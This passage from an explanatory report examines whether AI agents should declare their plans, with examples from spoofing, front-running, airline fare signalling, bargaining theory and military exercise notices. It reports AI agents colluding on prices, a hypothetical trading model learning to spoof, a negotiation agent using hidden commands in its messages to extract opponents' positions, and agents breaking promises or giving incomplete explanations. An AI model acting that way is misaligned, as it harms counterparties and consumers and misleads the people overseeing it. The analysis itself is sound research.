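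The appeal court distinguished lawful cancellation from spoofing by when the trader decides to cancel. A lawful trader is willing to trade when placing the order and cancels if something later happens, such as news that changes the price. A spoofer already intends to cancel when placing the order. A single cancelled order looks the same in both cases. The California grid operator had the same difficulty with companies that sold reserves and bought them back.

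Coscia's program made his intention unusually clear. The court's opinion, *USA v. Michael Coscia* (Ripple, 2017), says the program cancelled the large orders after a fraction of a second, when someone filled part of one, or when the small order was completely filled. A trader who wanted to sell 200 contracts would be pleased to have sold the first ten, but this program withdrew the rest after a partial sale. Davis Polk's *Spoofing Rule Governing Commodities Trading Survives Constitutional Vagueness Challenge* quotes the court's conclusion that the program was "specifically designed to cancel" large orders at risk of being filled.

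The trading records fitted this account. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, traders filled about 36 percent of Coscia's small orders but only 0.08 percent of his large ones. Records like these can show that a trader rarely completes large trades, but the trader may have an innocent reason, such as a cautious strategy.

The programmer, Jeremiah Park, testified that Coscia had asked for a program that would act "like a decoy", according to Cleary Gottlieb (2017). During the appeal, Judge Kenneth Ripple pointed to Park's testimony as critical evidence of intent. The court upheld Coscia's conviction and three-year prison sentence.

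Prosecutors therefore had a written rule that made sense only for spoofing, and a witness who could say who had asked for it and why. They didn't need Coscia to have declared his strategy in advance. If he had been required to declare it, he could have called it "market making", and that description might have been accepted until someone compared it with his orders.

### When nobody wrote the rule

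A firm might train a trading model in a simulated market and reward it for profit. The model could learn to place large orders on the opposite side of the market from its real trades and then cancel them, because this earns more. No programmer would have written a rule for cancelling, and the developer could truthfully testify that she only asked for profit.

Investigators could look for the rule by running a copy of the model in thousands of simulated markets, changing one fact at a time. If it places large sell orders when it has a small buy order waiting, but almost never does so otherwise, the large orders are probably there to get the small one filled. If it also cancels them whenever the queue ahead of them gets short, even when the price hasn't moved, it behaves much like Coscia's program. The firm would have to keep the exact version that made the trades, because a retrained model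 might behave differently.

This evidence would show what the orders were for, but US prosecutors would still need to prove that a person intended to spoof. They might find evidence of intent in the developer's messages, in a reward that favoured moving the price, or in test results that a manager saw before approving the model. The firm's response to a warning could matter most. European firms must monitor their own trading for signs of manipulation, so a manager who received an alert and left the model running would find it hard to claim they didn't know about possible manipulation.

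If liability depends on what a firm knew, firms have a reason not to find out what their models do. The duties to test algorithms, record approvals and explain AI decisions counter that incentive, because a firm that didn't check its models would have broken those rules even if nobody could prove spoofing. The penalty for poor records would have to be large enough that firms wouldn't rather accept it than produce the evidence.

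A trading agent that runs on a language model might also leave written reasons, as it would under Sato's proposed log. A note saying "place large sell order to push price down" would resemble Park's testimony. But the agent might write "reduce exposure" instead, and investigators would have to test that explanation against its orders in the same way.

EU law partly avoids the problem. Its market abuse regulation covers orders that give, or are likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price, and a regulator doesn't always have to prove that the trader meant to mislead. This makes the rule easier to apply to a learned model, because the regulator can start with the orders and their effect on the market. The regulator still has to distinguish spoofing from a market maker's ordinary cancellations of large orders that also moved the price, and the experiments with a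 copy of the model would help with that too.

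## Who else profits from reading the declarations?

Other traders can profit from an agent's declaration even when it is honest, whereas spoofers profit from placing orders they intend to cancel. If an agent announces a large purchase, someone else can buy first and sell at the higher price. If rival sellers announce price rises, they can raise their prices together at their customers' expense. The declarations in both cases would pass a conformance check.

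### Announcing a sale to attract buyers

A pension fund that has to sell a large block of shares to pay its pensioners may get a better price by announcing the sale in advance. Buyers who don't know why it is selling may suspect bad news and offer less. *Sunshine Trading and Financial Market Equilibrium* (Admati and Pfleiderer, 1991) models traders who announce the size of their orders in advance, which the industry calls sunshine trading. The announcement can show that the order isn't based on inside information, and it can bring buyers and sellers together at the same time. It typically lowers the announcer's trading costs, but it may help or hurt everyone else. For example, once the uninformed traders have announced their orders, a larger share of the remaining orders comes from traders with inside information, so a trader who doesn't announce may get a worse price.

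Sunshine trading depends on other people believing that the seller has no inside information. They may believe this of a pension fund but not of a company director.

### Trading against a forced seller

Suppose a fund must sell 50,000 shares that trade at $100, and every 10,000 shares sold lower the price by $1. If it sells secretly, the price falls to $95 and the fund gets $97.50 a share on average. Suppose instead that a rival knows about the sale and sells 20,000 shares first, at an average of $99. The fund then sells while the price falls from $98 to $93, and it gets $95.50 on average. The rival makes $100,000 by buying its 20,000 shares back at an average of $94 as the price recovers to $95. The fund receives $100,000 less than it would have from a secret sale.

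In *Predatory Trading*, Brunnermeier and Pedersen (2005) worked out when large traders would behave like this rival and when they would buy from the seller instead. Each trader in their model can hold only a limited position, so the outcome depends on how much room the others have left. If one of *n* equally large traders has to sell, the others prey on it when each already holds at least (*n* − 2)/(*n* − 1) of its limit, which is three-quarters with five traders. If they hold less, they compete to buy, and the seller can get more than it would from a secret sale. With only two traders the threshold is zero, so a single rival always preys on the seller.

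Traders don't usually keep much spare capacity, because it earns nothing. Brunnermeier and Pedersen show that traders fill so much of their capacity beforehand that predation must sometimes happen. A public announcement could still help if it attracted long-term investors from outside this group.

Everyone knows that index funds buy shares to match an index and not because of inside information, but this doesn't protect a fund from higher prices when it has to buy close to a known date. Since 1989, the company that runs the S&P share indices has announced changes about a week before making them. Brunnermeier and Pedersen cite evidence that the price of an added share jumps on the announcement, keeps rising until the share joins the index, and then partly falls back. Front-running would produce roughly this pattern, although ordinary buying pressure may explain some of it.

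This is a problem for anyone who wants to make an agent's declarations binding. Because of its $20,000 deposit, the fund in section 1 was better off selling within the declared hour unless waiting would gain it more than 40 cents a share. Rivals who knew the terms could push the price down by almost 40 cents for that hour and the fund would still sell. A larger deposit would make the declaration more credible, but it would also let rivals push the price down further. A longer selling period would help the fund because rivals couldn't be sure when to act.

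### The public waiting room on a blockchain

On the Ethereum blockchain, a transaction normally waits in a public pool, the mempool, until someone includes it in the next block of transactions. ESMA's *Maximal Extractable Value* (2025) explains that anyone can inspect pending transactions, and that the participants who assemble a block have considerable freedom in ordering them. A pending purchase is therefore a precise and truthful declaration that strangers can read before it takes effect.

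Many purchases go through automated exchanges, which hold a pool of two currencies. In a common design, the exchange sets prices so that multiplying the two amounts always gives the same number. If a pool holds 100 ether and $200,000, a buyer who spends $20,000 should receive 9.09 ether, ignoring fees. But a trader who sees the order coming can buy before it and sell after it, a tactic called a sandwich attack.

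| Step | Dollars in the pool | Ether in the pool | What the person trading receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 200,000 | 100.00 | |
| The attacker spends $10,000 | 210,000 | 95.24 | 4.76 ether |
| The buyer spends $20,000 | 230,000 | 86.96 | 8.28 ether |
| The attacker sells 4.76 ether | 218,059 | 91.72 | $11,941 |

The attacker makes about $1,940, and the buyer gets almost 9 percent less ether.

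The buyer can limit the damage by setting a minimum. If the order must yield at least 9 ether or fail, the attacker can spend only about $1,056 first and makes about $220. But the order may then fail if someone else buys first, and if the order is public, the attacker can see exactly how far to push the price.

Competition between attackers doesn't necessarily help the buyer. ESMA reports that attackers often pay most of their revenue, sometimes 90 percent or more, to whoever decides the order of transactions. In Brunnermeier and Pedersen's model, by contrast, the seller loses less when there are more predators, because they compete to buy the shares back.

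### How much traders lose

ESMA calls the available data sparse, and the published totals can be badly wrong. *When Frontrunning is Alchemy* was posted on the forum of Flashbots, which runs a private submission service. It examines a dashboard that reported $4.75 million in sandwich profits on Ethereum over 30 days in early 2026. Three trades in nearly worthless tokens accounted for 99 percent of those profits. In one of them, the dashboard recorded a loss of $1.79 million for someone who had spent $1.44. According to the post, correcting these three trades lowers the average loss per attack from about $98 to $22, which implies total losses of roughly $1.4 million for the month.

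The largest measured sums are on another blockchain, Solana, which has no public mempool and sends each transaction to a few upcoming block producers. *No Place to Hide* (Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues, 2026) counted 28 million sandwich attacks there between July 2023 and June 2026. The attackers made $383 million before fees, or about $14 an attack. Victims probably lost more than the attackers made. *Sandwiched and Silent* (Mancino and Rezzoli, 2025) estimated that in two months of attacks on private Ethereum transactions, victims lost $409,000 and attackers gained $294,000.

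### What private submission achieves

Many Ethereum users now send their transactions privately to the companies that build blocks. Heimbach and colleagues found that the share of exchange trades visible in the public mempool fell from 60 percent in mid-2023 to below 20 percent in mid-2026. Users' experience of sandwich attacks seems to be one reason. Mancino and Rezzoli found that 37 percent of users switched to private submission within 60 days of their first attack, rising to 54 percent by the seventh. Many others were trading again within hours, perhaps because they hadn't noticed the attack.

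Private submission helps a great deal but doesn't stop the attacks. Over three years, Heimbach and colleagues found 1.79 million sandwich attacks on public Ethereum transactions and 30,607 on private ones. The private count is incomplete because it covers only bots that specialised in private transactions. Mancino and Rezzoli had found 2,932 attacks on private transactions in two months of 2024. Heimbach and colleagues found far fewer for the same period, partly because gaps in the records had made some public transactions look private.

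All seven specialised bots appear to belong to one operator, which most likely gets its information from services called order-flow auctions. These show a user's pending trade to other traders, who bid for the right to trade immediately after it, and the user gets part of the proceeds. One service, MEV-Share, lets users choose which details to reveal and publishes a scrambled identifier for each transaction. Another, MEVBlocker, mixes real transactions with decoys and leaves out the minimum amount the buyer will accept. A trader who watches both can scramble MEVBlocker's identifiers in the same way and look for matches. A match shows that the transaction is real and may add missing details.

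Each service could be reasonably safe alone and still leak information when a user's wallet sends the same transaction to both. Of the victims that Heimbach and colleagues could trace to any such auction, 28 percent had appeared in both services. A larger group had gone through a service that shows full details to approved traders. The data can't prove that the attacker used either route.

Private transactions can also become public by accident. Ethereum sometimes discards a block after broadcasting it, and anyone can then read the trades inside before they enter a later block. When a trade had appeared only in a discarded block, few bots competed for it, and the median profit from an attack was $37 after fees. When the trade had also reached the public mempool, the median profit was one cent, because competition had pushed up the fees.

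Some attackers didn't need to see a pending transaction. On the blockchain Base, three wallets repeated a similar trade about every two minutes, more than 230 times in total, and a bot placed its own trades before and after theirs. The bot earned only $206 before fees, but an AI agent that made larger trades on a regular schedule would be worth more effort to attack. Keeping such an agent's declarations secret wouldn't protect it if attackers could predict its trades from its past behaviour.

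### Rivals who announce their prices

In the early 1990s, US airlines sent their fares to the Airline Tariff Publishing Company, which passed them on to travel agents and to the other airlines. A fare could have a "first ticket date", before which nobody could buy it.

Suppose two airlines charge $200 for the same route. One files a $240 fare to go on sale in two weeks, but keeps selling at $200 until then and so loses no passengers. If the other files $240 for the same date, both fares go up. If it files $220, the first can change its filing to $220. If it does nothing, the first withdraws the increase. The airlines can negotiate this way without meeting, and passengers can't respond because the $240 fare isn't yet on sale.

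In December 1992, the US government sued eight airlines and the Airline Tariff Publishing Company for conspiring to restrain competition, according to the Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* on its settlement with United and USAir. The department's *United States v. Airline Tariff Publishing Company, et al* (1994) gave notice of another proposed settlement. The settlements stopped the airlines from announcing most fare increases before passengers could buy the tickets. Because the airlines settled, no trial court decided whether they had broken the law.

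A drone operator announces its route before takeoff so that others can adjust, which benefits everyone nearby. The airlines' announcements also let others adjust, but the airlines benefited and passengers paid for it. Because it could withdraw its announcement, the first airline to announce a higher price could test it without risking any sales.

European regulators had similar concerns about container shipping. Carriers announced price increases three to five weeks ahead and could change them at any time, according to Out-Law's *European Commission accepts price transparency commitments by container liner shipping companies*. They gave only the size of the increase, not the final price. The European Commission (2016) worried that customers couldn't rely on such announcements, and that carriers could therefore adjust their prices without risking the loss of business.

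Fourteen carriers agreed to stop these announcements. They would instead publish actual prices up to 31 days before the prices took effect, and would be bound by them as maximums, according to MarineLink's *EU Accepts Antitrust Concessions from Maersk, MSC, Others* (2016). The Commission closed the case without finding an infringement, and the commitments lasted three years from December 2016, as HLPFI's *Commission ends container antitrust case* reports.

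The new announcements were more useful to customers, who could compare complete prices and know the most they would pay. But because the announced price was only a maximum, a carrier could still announce a high price, see whether its rivals followed, and cut the price if they didn't. This would be riskier than before, because customers already booking could see the high price and go elsewhere.

### Pricing agents that can talk

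Software agents can do what the airlines did, and much faster. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), language-model agents acted as sellers over 30 rounds. When they could message one another, they tried to coordinate much more often and asked for higher, increasingly similar prices. Without messages, they stopped pricing above the competitive level after the first ten rounds. However, the sellers that could communicate made less total profit, because their high prices began to pay off only towards the end.

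Agents can also reach high prices without exchanging messages. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) builds on an earlier experiment by Fish and colleagues in which two pricing agents reached prices above the competitive level. Each agent saw only past prices and sales, and wrote private plans for its own later use. Banning public declarations would therefore not be enough to prevent collusion, although publishing those private plans would probably make collusion easier.

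Collusion without messages may be less common in real markets than in these experiments. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), prices were 36 percent above the competitive level with three patient agents, 11 percent with four and 3 percent with five. Prices stayed near the competitive level when the researchers put language-model agents against a simpler type of learning program, which couldn't interpret the language models' attempts to cooperate through prices. A common format for declaring intentions could remove that obstacle by letting every agent read the others' plans.

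### Who should see the plan, and when

Agents could file their plans only with a regulator. This would prevent front-running and collusion as long as the plans stayed confidential. The regulator could still object before the agent acted. But the agent would give up the buyers that sunshine trading attracts, and nobody else could plan around its actions. The regulator's database would also be very valuable to a thief, like the source code that US trading firms didn't want to hand over. Hedge funds limit this risk by dividing their business between several banks and brokers, so that each knows only part of their position.

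Sharing a plan with a few private companies may be worse than publishing it. Brunnermeier and Pedersen recommend that any disclosure reach as many traders as possible, because predatory trading is most severe when few traders engage in it. Their advice suits large share sales better than blockchain trades, where competition between attackers mainly raised the fees those attackers paid.

Publishing the plan after the trade stops people from trading ahead of it, but makes it a log that gives nobody time to respond. A regulator could instead publish totals. These work well when people need to know how busy something, such as a power line, will be, but not who will use it. They are less useful against front-running, because someone who knows that funds will sell a total of 500,000 shares can sell first without knowing which funds are selling. Totals also fail when there are very few participants.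 If a regulator published the combined capacity that two airlines planned to offer, each could subtract its own figure and learn the other's.

Encryption is more promising for trades on a blockchain. The user encrypts the transaction, and the network reveals its contents only after fixing its place in the order. The buyer in the example above would then get 9.09 ether, unless the attacker guessed the trade. Heimbach and colleagues note that the wallet or application could still leak the trade before encrypting it. Hiding trades also delays the price information they provide, and may reduce the payments users receive from order-flow auctions.

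A batch auction executes all trades at one price, so their order doesn't matter. In Brunnermeier and Pedersen's model, a batch auction leads a forced seller's rivals to buy instead of sell, but they don't buy enough to keep the price from falling too far.

### Committing to a plan without revealing it

An agent can also prove later that it had a plan without showing the plan to anyone beforehand. This method, commit-and-reveal, would work as follows for an agent that plans to sell 50,000 shares on 4 March:

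1. The agent writes down the number of shares and the time of the sale, and adds a long random number.
2. It puts the text through a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a short string of characters. On 3 March it publishes this string, which acts as a fingerprint of the plan. In practice nobody can work backwards from the fingerprint to the plan, or find a different plan with the same fingerprint.
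3. On 4 March the agent sells the shares.
4. On 5 March it publishes the plan and the random number. Anyone can repeat the calculation and check that the result matches the fingerprint.
5. They can then compare the plan with the trading record.

Without the random number, a rival could calculate the fingerprint of every likely plan, such as selling 10,000, 20,000 or 30,000 shares in each hour of the day, and see which one matched.

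A match proves that the agent had written this plan by 3 March and hasn't changed it since. It doesn't prove that the agent meant to carry out the plan or had no other. The agent could publish one fingerprint for a sale and another for a purchase, then reveal whichever looked better on 5 March. A rule would have to allow each agent only one fingerprint per period and penalise any agent that didn't reveal its plan. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes ERC-8033, a proposed Ethereum standard for groups of AI agents, which combines commit-and-reveal with deposits. Like the withdrawal fee in section 3, the deposit would have to exceed what an agent could gain by not revealing its plan.

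Hiding the plan also makes a deposit safer for the agent. The fund that would lose $20,000 unless it sold within an hour was vulnerable because its rivals knew which hour. If they saw only a fingerprint of the plan, they wouldn't know when to push the price down, or even whether the fund was buying or selling.

If only agents with large trades had to publish a fingerprint, publishing one would still reveal that an agent planned a large trade. Every agent could instead publish one each day, even when it planned to do nothing, so that publishing one would reveal very little.

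If an agent publishes only a fingerprint of its plan, nobody else can act on the plan in time. A drone can't use the fingerprint of another drone's route to avoid it, a risk officer can't object to a sale she can't see, and buyers can't set money aside for that sale. An agent could partly solve this by making a separate fingerprint for each part of its plan. A delivery drone could then show nearby operators its route and times but keep its customer's name hidden. An agent could also file the full plan with a regulator and publish only the fingerprint, so that the regulator could object beforehand and the public could later check that nobody had altered the filing.

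Commit-and-reveal would have stopped the airlines from bargaining through announced fares, because neither could have read the other's offer before the new fares went on sale. But revealing the plans later could help a cartel that already had a secret agreement, because each member could check whether the others had planned to keep to it and punish any that hadn't. Where collusion is the main danger, it would be safer for agents to reveal their plans only to the regulator, even after they have acted.

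## What does declaring a plan do in a negotiation or between rivals?

In a negotiation, announcing a plan changes what the other side will accept. A buyer who truthfully declares the most she would pay will probably end up paying it. If she can instead bind herself to a lower figure, she may pay less than if she had kept quiet. Requiring declarations can therefore move money from one side to the other even when every declaration is accurate. Between rival states, a further problem is that no court can penalise a government for misleading its neighbours about its troops.

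### A limit that binds the buyer

Suppose an agent wants to buy a batch of parts that is worth $100 to its principal and $60 to the seller. Any price in between leaves both better off, so they have $40 to divide. Even if both know these figures, the price isn't settled, because the buyer would pay $95 rather than lose the deal, the seller would accept $65 rather than lose it, and each knows this about the other.

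*An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) argued that a bargainer can gain an advantage by giving up the freedom to concede. In its example, a buyer who values a house at $20,000 makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. A price of $17,000 would then cost him $22,000, so the seller has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

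The buyer of the parts could do the same. If the seller would otherwise have held out for $90, a binding announcement of "I will not pay more than $80" saves the buyer $10. A binding limit of $65 would leave the seller only $5 of the gain. But if the buyer would forfeit only $20 for exceeding that limit, the seller can ignore it and hold out for $79, because the buyer would pay $99 in total and still gain. To make the $65 limit hold, the forfeit has to be at least $35, the difference between the limit and what the parts are worth to the buyer. *Commitment Tactics* (2009) uses the term "partial" for commitments that a negotiator can revoke at a cost.

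An agent's instructions can also serve as the commitment. Schelling describes a buyer's agent whose board has authorised $16,000 and cannot meet again for months. If the seller knows this, arguing with the agent is pointless. A company could do the same with software by setting a cap in its payment system, outside the language model's control, and showing the seller a signed copy. But the cap is hardly a commitment if the company can change it in a minute, because the seller could telephone and ask the company to raise it. Schelling saw the same weakness in the bet, since the seller could pay the third party a little to release the buyer.

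Whether a principal wants the other side to see its agent's spending limit depends on how it chose that limit. Google's payment protocol hides a customer's $120 limit from the shop, which helps her if $120 is the most she would pay. If she would pay $120 but has locked her agent at $105, she would want the shop to know. A rule requiring every agent to declare its spending limit would therefore hurt principals who set the limit at the most they would pay and help those who deliberately set it lower.

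### When both sides commit

The seller can bind itself too. If it commits to accepting no less than $90 while the buyer commits to paying no more than $70, they can't trade, and they lose the whole $40 they could have gained by trading. Schelling imagines two people bargaining by letter. An offer becomes binding when its writer signs it, but the other person learns of it only when the letter arrives. The first firm offer wins unless the letters cross. Someone known to be unable to receive messages has an advantage, because the other side can't deter them from committing.

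Suppose the buyer and seller must decide at the same moment whether to commit or stay flexible. If only one commits, it gets $35 and the other gets $5. If neither commits, each gets $20, and if both do, they get nothing. If both are equally likely to commit, the only stable probability is three in four. Committing then earns $35 a quarter of the time, or $8.75 on average, and staying flexible earns the same average. Both commit in nine cases out of 16, so most negotiations fail. Each side would do better if neither could commit, but if only one side gave up that option, it would usually get $5.

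Requiring agents to file a binding price limit before talks begin would encourage this outcome. Making them file in turn would prevent the limits from crossing, but would give whoever filed first an advantage, as with drone operators competing for airspace.

### When talk that binds nobody helps

Cheap talk about price usually fails because every buyer wants to seem reluctant. But *Cheap talk can matter in bargaining* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) shows in a model that talk can help by affecting whether serious bargaining takes place at all. A buyer who admits to being keen may pay more but is more likely to get the seller to negotiate.

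Suppose the seller of the parts always negotiates with buyers who say they are keen, and the price is then $75. It negotiates with other buyers only half the time, at a price of $65. A buyer who values the parts at $100 gains $25 by saying it is keen, and would gain only $17.50 on average by pretending not to be. A buyer who values them at $70 would lose $5 at the higher price, so it is better off saying it isn't keen, which gains it $2.50 on average. Both buyers therefore tell the truth about whether they are keen, but neither reveals the most it would pay.

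Sellers on eBay appear to make a similar trade-off. *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling* (Backus, Blake and Tadelis, 2019) studied millions of online bargaining interactions and found that items listed at multiples of $100 received offers 8 to 12 percent lower but were 15 to 25 percent more likely to sell. Buyers seem to take a round number as a sign that the seller wants a deal, and a seller who is prepared to wait has no reason to use one.

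Talk can also help when the parties have more than a price to discuss. *Cheap Talk in Bilateral Trade* (Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser, 2026) proves that talk cannot raise either side's expected gain when a seller posts a price for a single good and both sides' values are private and independent. The paper also gives an example in which talk helps both sides. A dealer has one car, which cost her $30, and the customer doesn't yet know whether it is red or blue. Half of customers will pay $40 for their favourite colour and nothing for the other. The rest will pay $48 for their favourite and $46 for the other.

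If customers say nothing, the dealer profits most by charging $46. If a customer says she prefers red and the car is red, the dealer profits more by charging $40, because that price also attracts the customers who insist on their colour. The dealer's average profit rises from $8 to $9, and the average customer's gain rises from 50 cents to $2.

Another of their examples gives less support for a duty to declare. A seller with two products asks the buyer which one he values more, and then sets her prices. Her average profit rises from $335 to $339, while the buyer's gain falls from $15 to $11, so the question moves $4 to the seller without creating any extra value. The buyer would like to stay silent, but the seller can treat silence as a preference for the first product.

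### Why some worthwhile deals fail under any rule

Suppose a rule makes both sides declare what the parts are worth to them, and sets the price halfway between. If the buyer honestly declares $100 and the seller honestly declares $60, the price is $80. A buyer who declares $90 instead pays only $75. This loses the buyer the deal only if the seller's value is between $90 and $100, when the buyer would have gained at most $5. The seller has a similar reason to overstate their value. When both sides misstate their values, they sometimes miss a deal that would have benefited them both.

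A different rule would charge the buyer the seller's declared value and pay the seller the buyer's declared value. Each declaration would then affect whether the deal happened but not the declarer's own price, so neither side would have a reason to lie. If the seller declared $60 and the buyer declared $100, the buyer would pay $60, the seller would receive $100, and somebody else would have to provide the missing $40.

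Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no rule avoids this problem. If each side's value is private and independent, the values can fall anywhere in two overlapping ranges, and either side may refuse to take part, no rule can produce every worthwhile deal without outside money. If both values are equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100, the subsidy must average at least $16.67 per negotiation, which equals the average gain per negotiation from those deals.

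Without a subsidy, the best rule produces a sale only if the buyer's value is at least $25 above the seller's. A sealed-offer rule achieves this by setting the price halfway between the two offers whenever the buyer's is higher. In equilibrium, a seller who values the parts at $60 asks for $65 and a buyer who values them at $100 offers $75, so they trade at $70. A buyer who values them at $80 offers $61.67, which is less than the seller's $65, so a deal worth $20 fails. About 44 percent of worthwhile deals fail under this rule, but the traders lose only about 16 percent of the possible gains because the failed deals are the less valuable ones.

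The theorem also applies when agents are required to declare their limits, as long as they can still refuse a deal. If a regulator ordered both agents to state their true limits, they would misstate them in their own favor unless the regulator could check the figures or reward honesty with outside money. It could rarely check them, because the most a company would have paid is recorded, if anywhere, only in the agent's instructions, which the company can write to suit the rule.

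Declarations can still be useful in bargaining. Under a fixed price, nobody has to declare a value, and *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) shows that the traders lose at most half the possible gains if the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value. Verifiable evidence helps more. Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser cite a model by Mao, Paes Leme and Wang in which both sides can disclose such evidence, and the best way of exchanging it produces every worthwhile deal. A supplier's agent could offer this kind of evidence by showing audited costs, but that would weaken its bargaining position on price.

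Valley, Thompson and colleagues (2002) found in *How Communication Improves Efficiency in Bargaining Games* that players who could talk beforehand exceeded the theoretical limit on efficiency, especially when they talked face to face. They often agreed on a single price that reflected both their values. Farrell and Rabin interpret an earlier report of this work as a sign that some people tell the truth despite having reasons to lie. An agent with the same habit would help the two sides find deals, but its principal would lose money whenever the other agent was less honest.

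### Declaring authority instead of limits

An agent can declare a lot without revealing its price limit or strategy. It could state which company it represents, that it is software, whether it can sign a contract, who must approve the deal if it can't, and when its offer expires. This would keep the other side from spending a long time negotiating with an agent that has no power to agree. The company could confirm most of these details in a signed credential, so the other side wouldn't have to rely on the agent's word.

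A test case in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026), a benchmark of agents' loyalty, shows the difference between revealing a seller's minimum price and revealing that the seller's agent is an AI. The owner of a 2019 Honda Civic tells an agent to ask for $15,000, accept no less than $12,000, keep that minimum secret and not mention that it is an AI. The buyer first asks for the lowest price the seller would take. An honest answer could cost the owner up to $3,000, while admitting to being an AI would probably cost much less. A law could require the agent to disclose that it is an AI but still let it keep the minimum secret.

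However, authority and price sometimes overlap. "I can't go above $70 without my manager" describes the agent's authority, but it is also the kind of bargaining limit Schelling described. If a selling agent had to say whether it was authorised to accept each price a buyer named, the buyer could ask about $14,000, then $13,000, then $12,000, and find the minimum without making an offer. A safer rule would require an answer only after the other side had made a binding offer, and would let the agent reject the offer without saying whether it could have accepted.

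### Competitions between AI negotiators

The largest experiment so far suggests that negotiators who reveal too much get worse deals. In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025), 253 people wrote instructions for agents running GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The agents negotiated with one another about 120,000 times over a tenancy, a job offer and the price of a chair.

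The agent that won the most value for itself used hidden commands in its messages to make its opponents reveal their positions. Whenever an opponent then offered worse terms than it had revealed, the agent asked, "how am I supposed to do that?" The other agents rated it among the worst 4 percent to deal with, which lowered its overall score. The agent's author worked for a company that sells AI negotiation to large corporations, so similar methods may already be in commercial use.

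The overall winner in Vaccaro and colleagues' study worked out its priorities and walk-away price before each negotiation, and its instructions included safeguards to stop opponents from reading this preparation. It reached agreement in 81 percent of its negotiations and ranked in the 99th percentile for the total value it created and the 93rd for the value it kept. An agent can therefore find good deals for both sides while hiding its strategy. Friendlier agents reached more deals but kept less of the value in each. The study measured results and tone, not how much each agent disclosed, so it doesn't show how much a principal loses for each fact its agent reveals.

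An agent whose limit leaks mainly loses value to the other side, but a bad result can also have other causes. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) compares agents' supply-chain bargaining with a theoretical equilibrium to separate the value an agent hands to the other side from the value it destroys by delaying or by accepting terms worse than no deal.

Software outside the model can prevent some of these losses. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) tested nine language models in a simulated market of carriers and shippers, for 40 negotiation days per model in each role. The models knew their exact limits, and the tournament enforced the same rules on their offers as on those of simpler programs. Such enforcement can stop an agent from agreeing to a price below its minimum, but not from mentioning that minimum in conversation. Preventing that would require a filter on its messages or,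 better, a design in which the model that writes the messages never learns the figure.

### Notice of military exercises

Armies also have reasons to declare some plans and hide others. A large exercise near a border can look like preparation for an attack, so a government gains by explaining that it is only an exercise, whether it wants to avoid a war or start one.

European states, the United States and Canada began announcing their large military exercises under the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, which called for 21 days' notice of exercises with more than 25,000 troops. Its successor, the Vienna Document, requires 42 days' notice. This applies from 9,000 troops, and states must allow foreign observers from 13,000, according to *Parliamentary measure aims to modernize sharing of military information* (2012), from the Parliamentary Assembly of the Organization for Security and Co-operation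 in Europe. The organization's 57 members include Russia and the United States.

States also exchange data on their forces and major weapons every year, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Vienna Document*. They can inspect one another's exercises, but no state has to accept more than three such inspections a year. The commitments are political, so a state that breaks them faces protests and suspicion but no legal penalty.

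The rules exempt exercises that commanders call without warning their own troops. A state has to announce these only when they begin. The exemption makes sense, because a test of readiness shows little if the soldiers have six weeks to prepare. But it also lets a government assemble a large force without notice. Russia ordered a snap exercise of about 150,000 troops in February 2014, as it was seizing Crimea.

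A state can also stay below the thresholds by splitting an exercise, because the count covers only troops under a single operational command. If 36,000 troops train as three separate exercises of 12,000, the state must announce all three but need not admit observers to any. If they train as five exercises of 7,200, it need not announce any of them. South Korea makes splitting harder for company insiders by adding up their trades over six months. A military version would have to combine exercises close together in time that served the same plan, and states would argue about which ones qualified.

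For their Zapad military exercise in September 2017, Russia and Belarus declared about 12,700 troops, just below the threshold for mandatory observers. Western officials spoke of as many as 100,000, and NATO said afterwards that the exercise had been significantly larger than announced. Much of the difference arose because Russia counted simultaneous drills elsewhere as separate exercises. Belarus invited some foreign observers anyway, but they could watch only the part on its territory.

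### What the notices achieved

Notices can be useful even when some governments cheat, because they make an unannounced exercise more suspicious. Suppose that of 200 large exercises, ten are cover for an attack. If governments announce 180 of the 190 ordinary ones and five of the ten dangerous ones, 15 take place without notice. An unannounced exercise then has a one in three chance of being cover for an attack, compared with one in 20 for large exercises in general. But if governments use the snap-exercise exemption for half the ordinary ones, 100 take place without notice and only five are dangerous. The chance is again one in 20, so neighbours learn nothing from the lack of notice.

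This is a good reason to narrow the exemption. Even the PIR Center (2022), a Russian think tank, suggested that Russia could be more open about its unannounced readiness checks and hold major exercises with full observation.

The Vienna Document also lets governments question each other about military activities. Before the exercise "Union Resolve 2022" in Belarus, Russia's defence minister said that the number of participants would stay within the document's limits. According to Motolko.help's *The Baltic states activated the risk reduction mechanism of the Vienna Document*, the Baltic states formally asked Belarus to explain the exercise, and Belarus had 48 hours to reply. The exercise was due to end on 20 February, and on 24 February Russian troops invaded Ukraine, some of them from Belarus. The procedure could not stop the invasion, but it required Belarus to give an answer that other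 governments could compare with satellite images of the troops.

*Recent Developments in the Field of Arms Control* (von Arx, 2012), in the *OSCE Yearbook 2011*, described the Vienna Document as one of three key instruments for making European armed forces predictable. The other two have since become much weaker. Russia left the treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe in 2023, and NATO members then suspended it. The United States and Russia have both left the Open Skies Treaty, which let states photograph one another's territory from the air and so check declarations independently.

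The Vienna Document remains formally in force, but Russia has largely stopped taking part since the invasion of Ukraine. All members must agree to any change to the thresholds. Belarus still invited observers to Zapad 2025, and American officers attended. Belarus said about 7,000 troops were taking part on its territory, while Vladimir Putin put the total for the whole exercise at 100,000.

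## Do AI agents do what they say they will do?

AI agents often don't do what they say they will. In recent experiments, language-model agents abandoned most of their longer plans, broke promises to other agents when they stood to gain, and gave explanations that left out what had influenced them. The rates varied widely with the task, the model and the software around it. Some departures were mistakes or sensible changes of plan, which a simple check of actions against declarations can't distinguish from lies.

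### Following a declared plan

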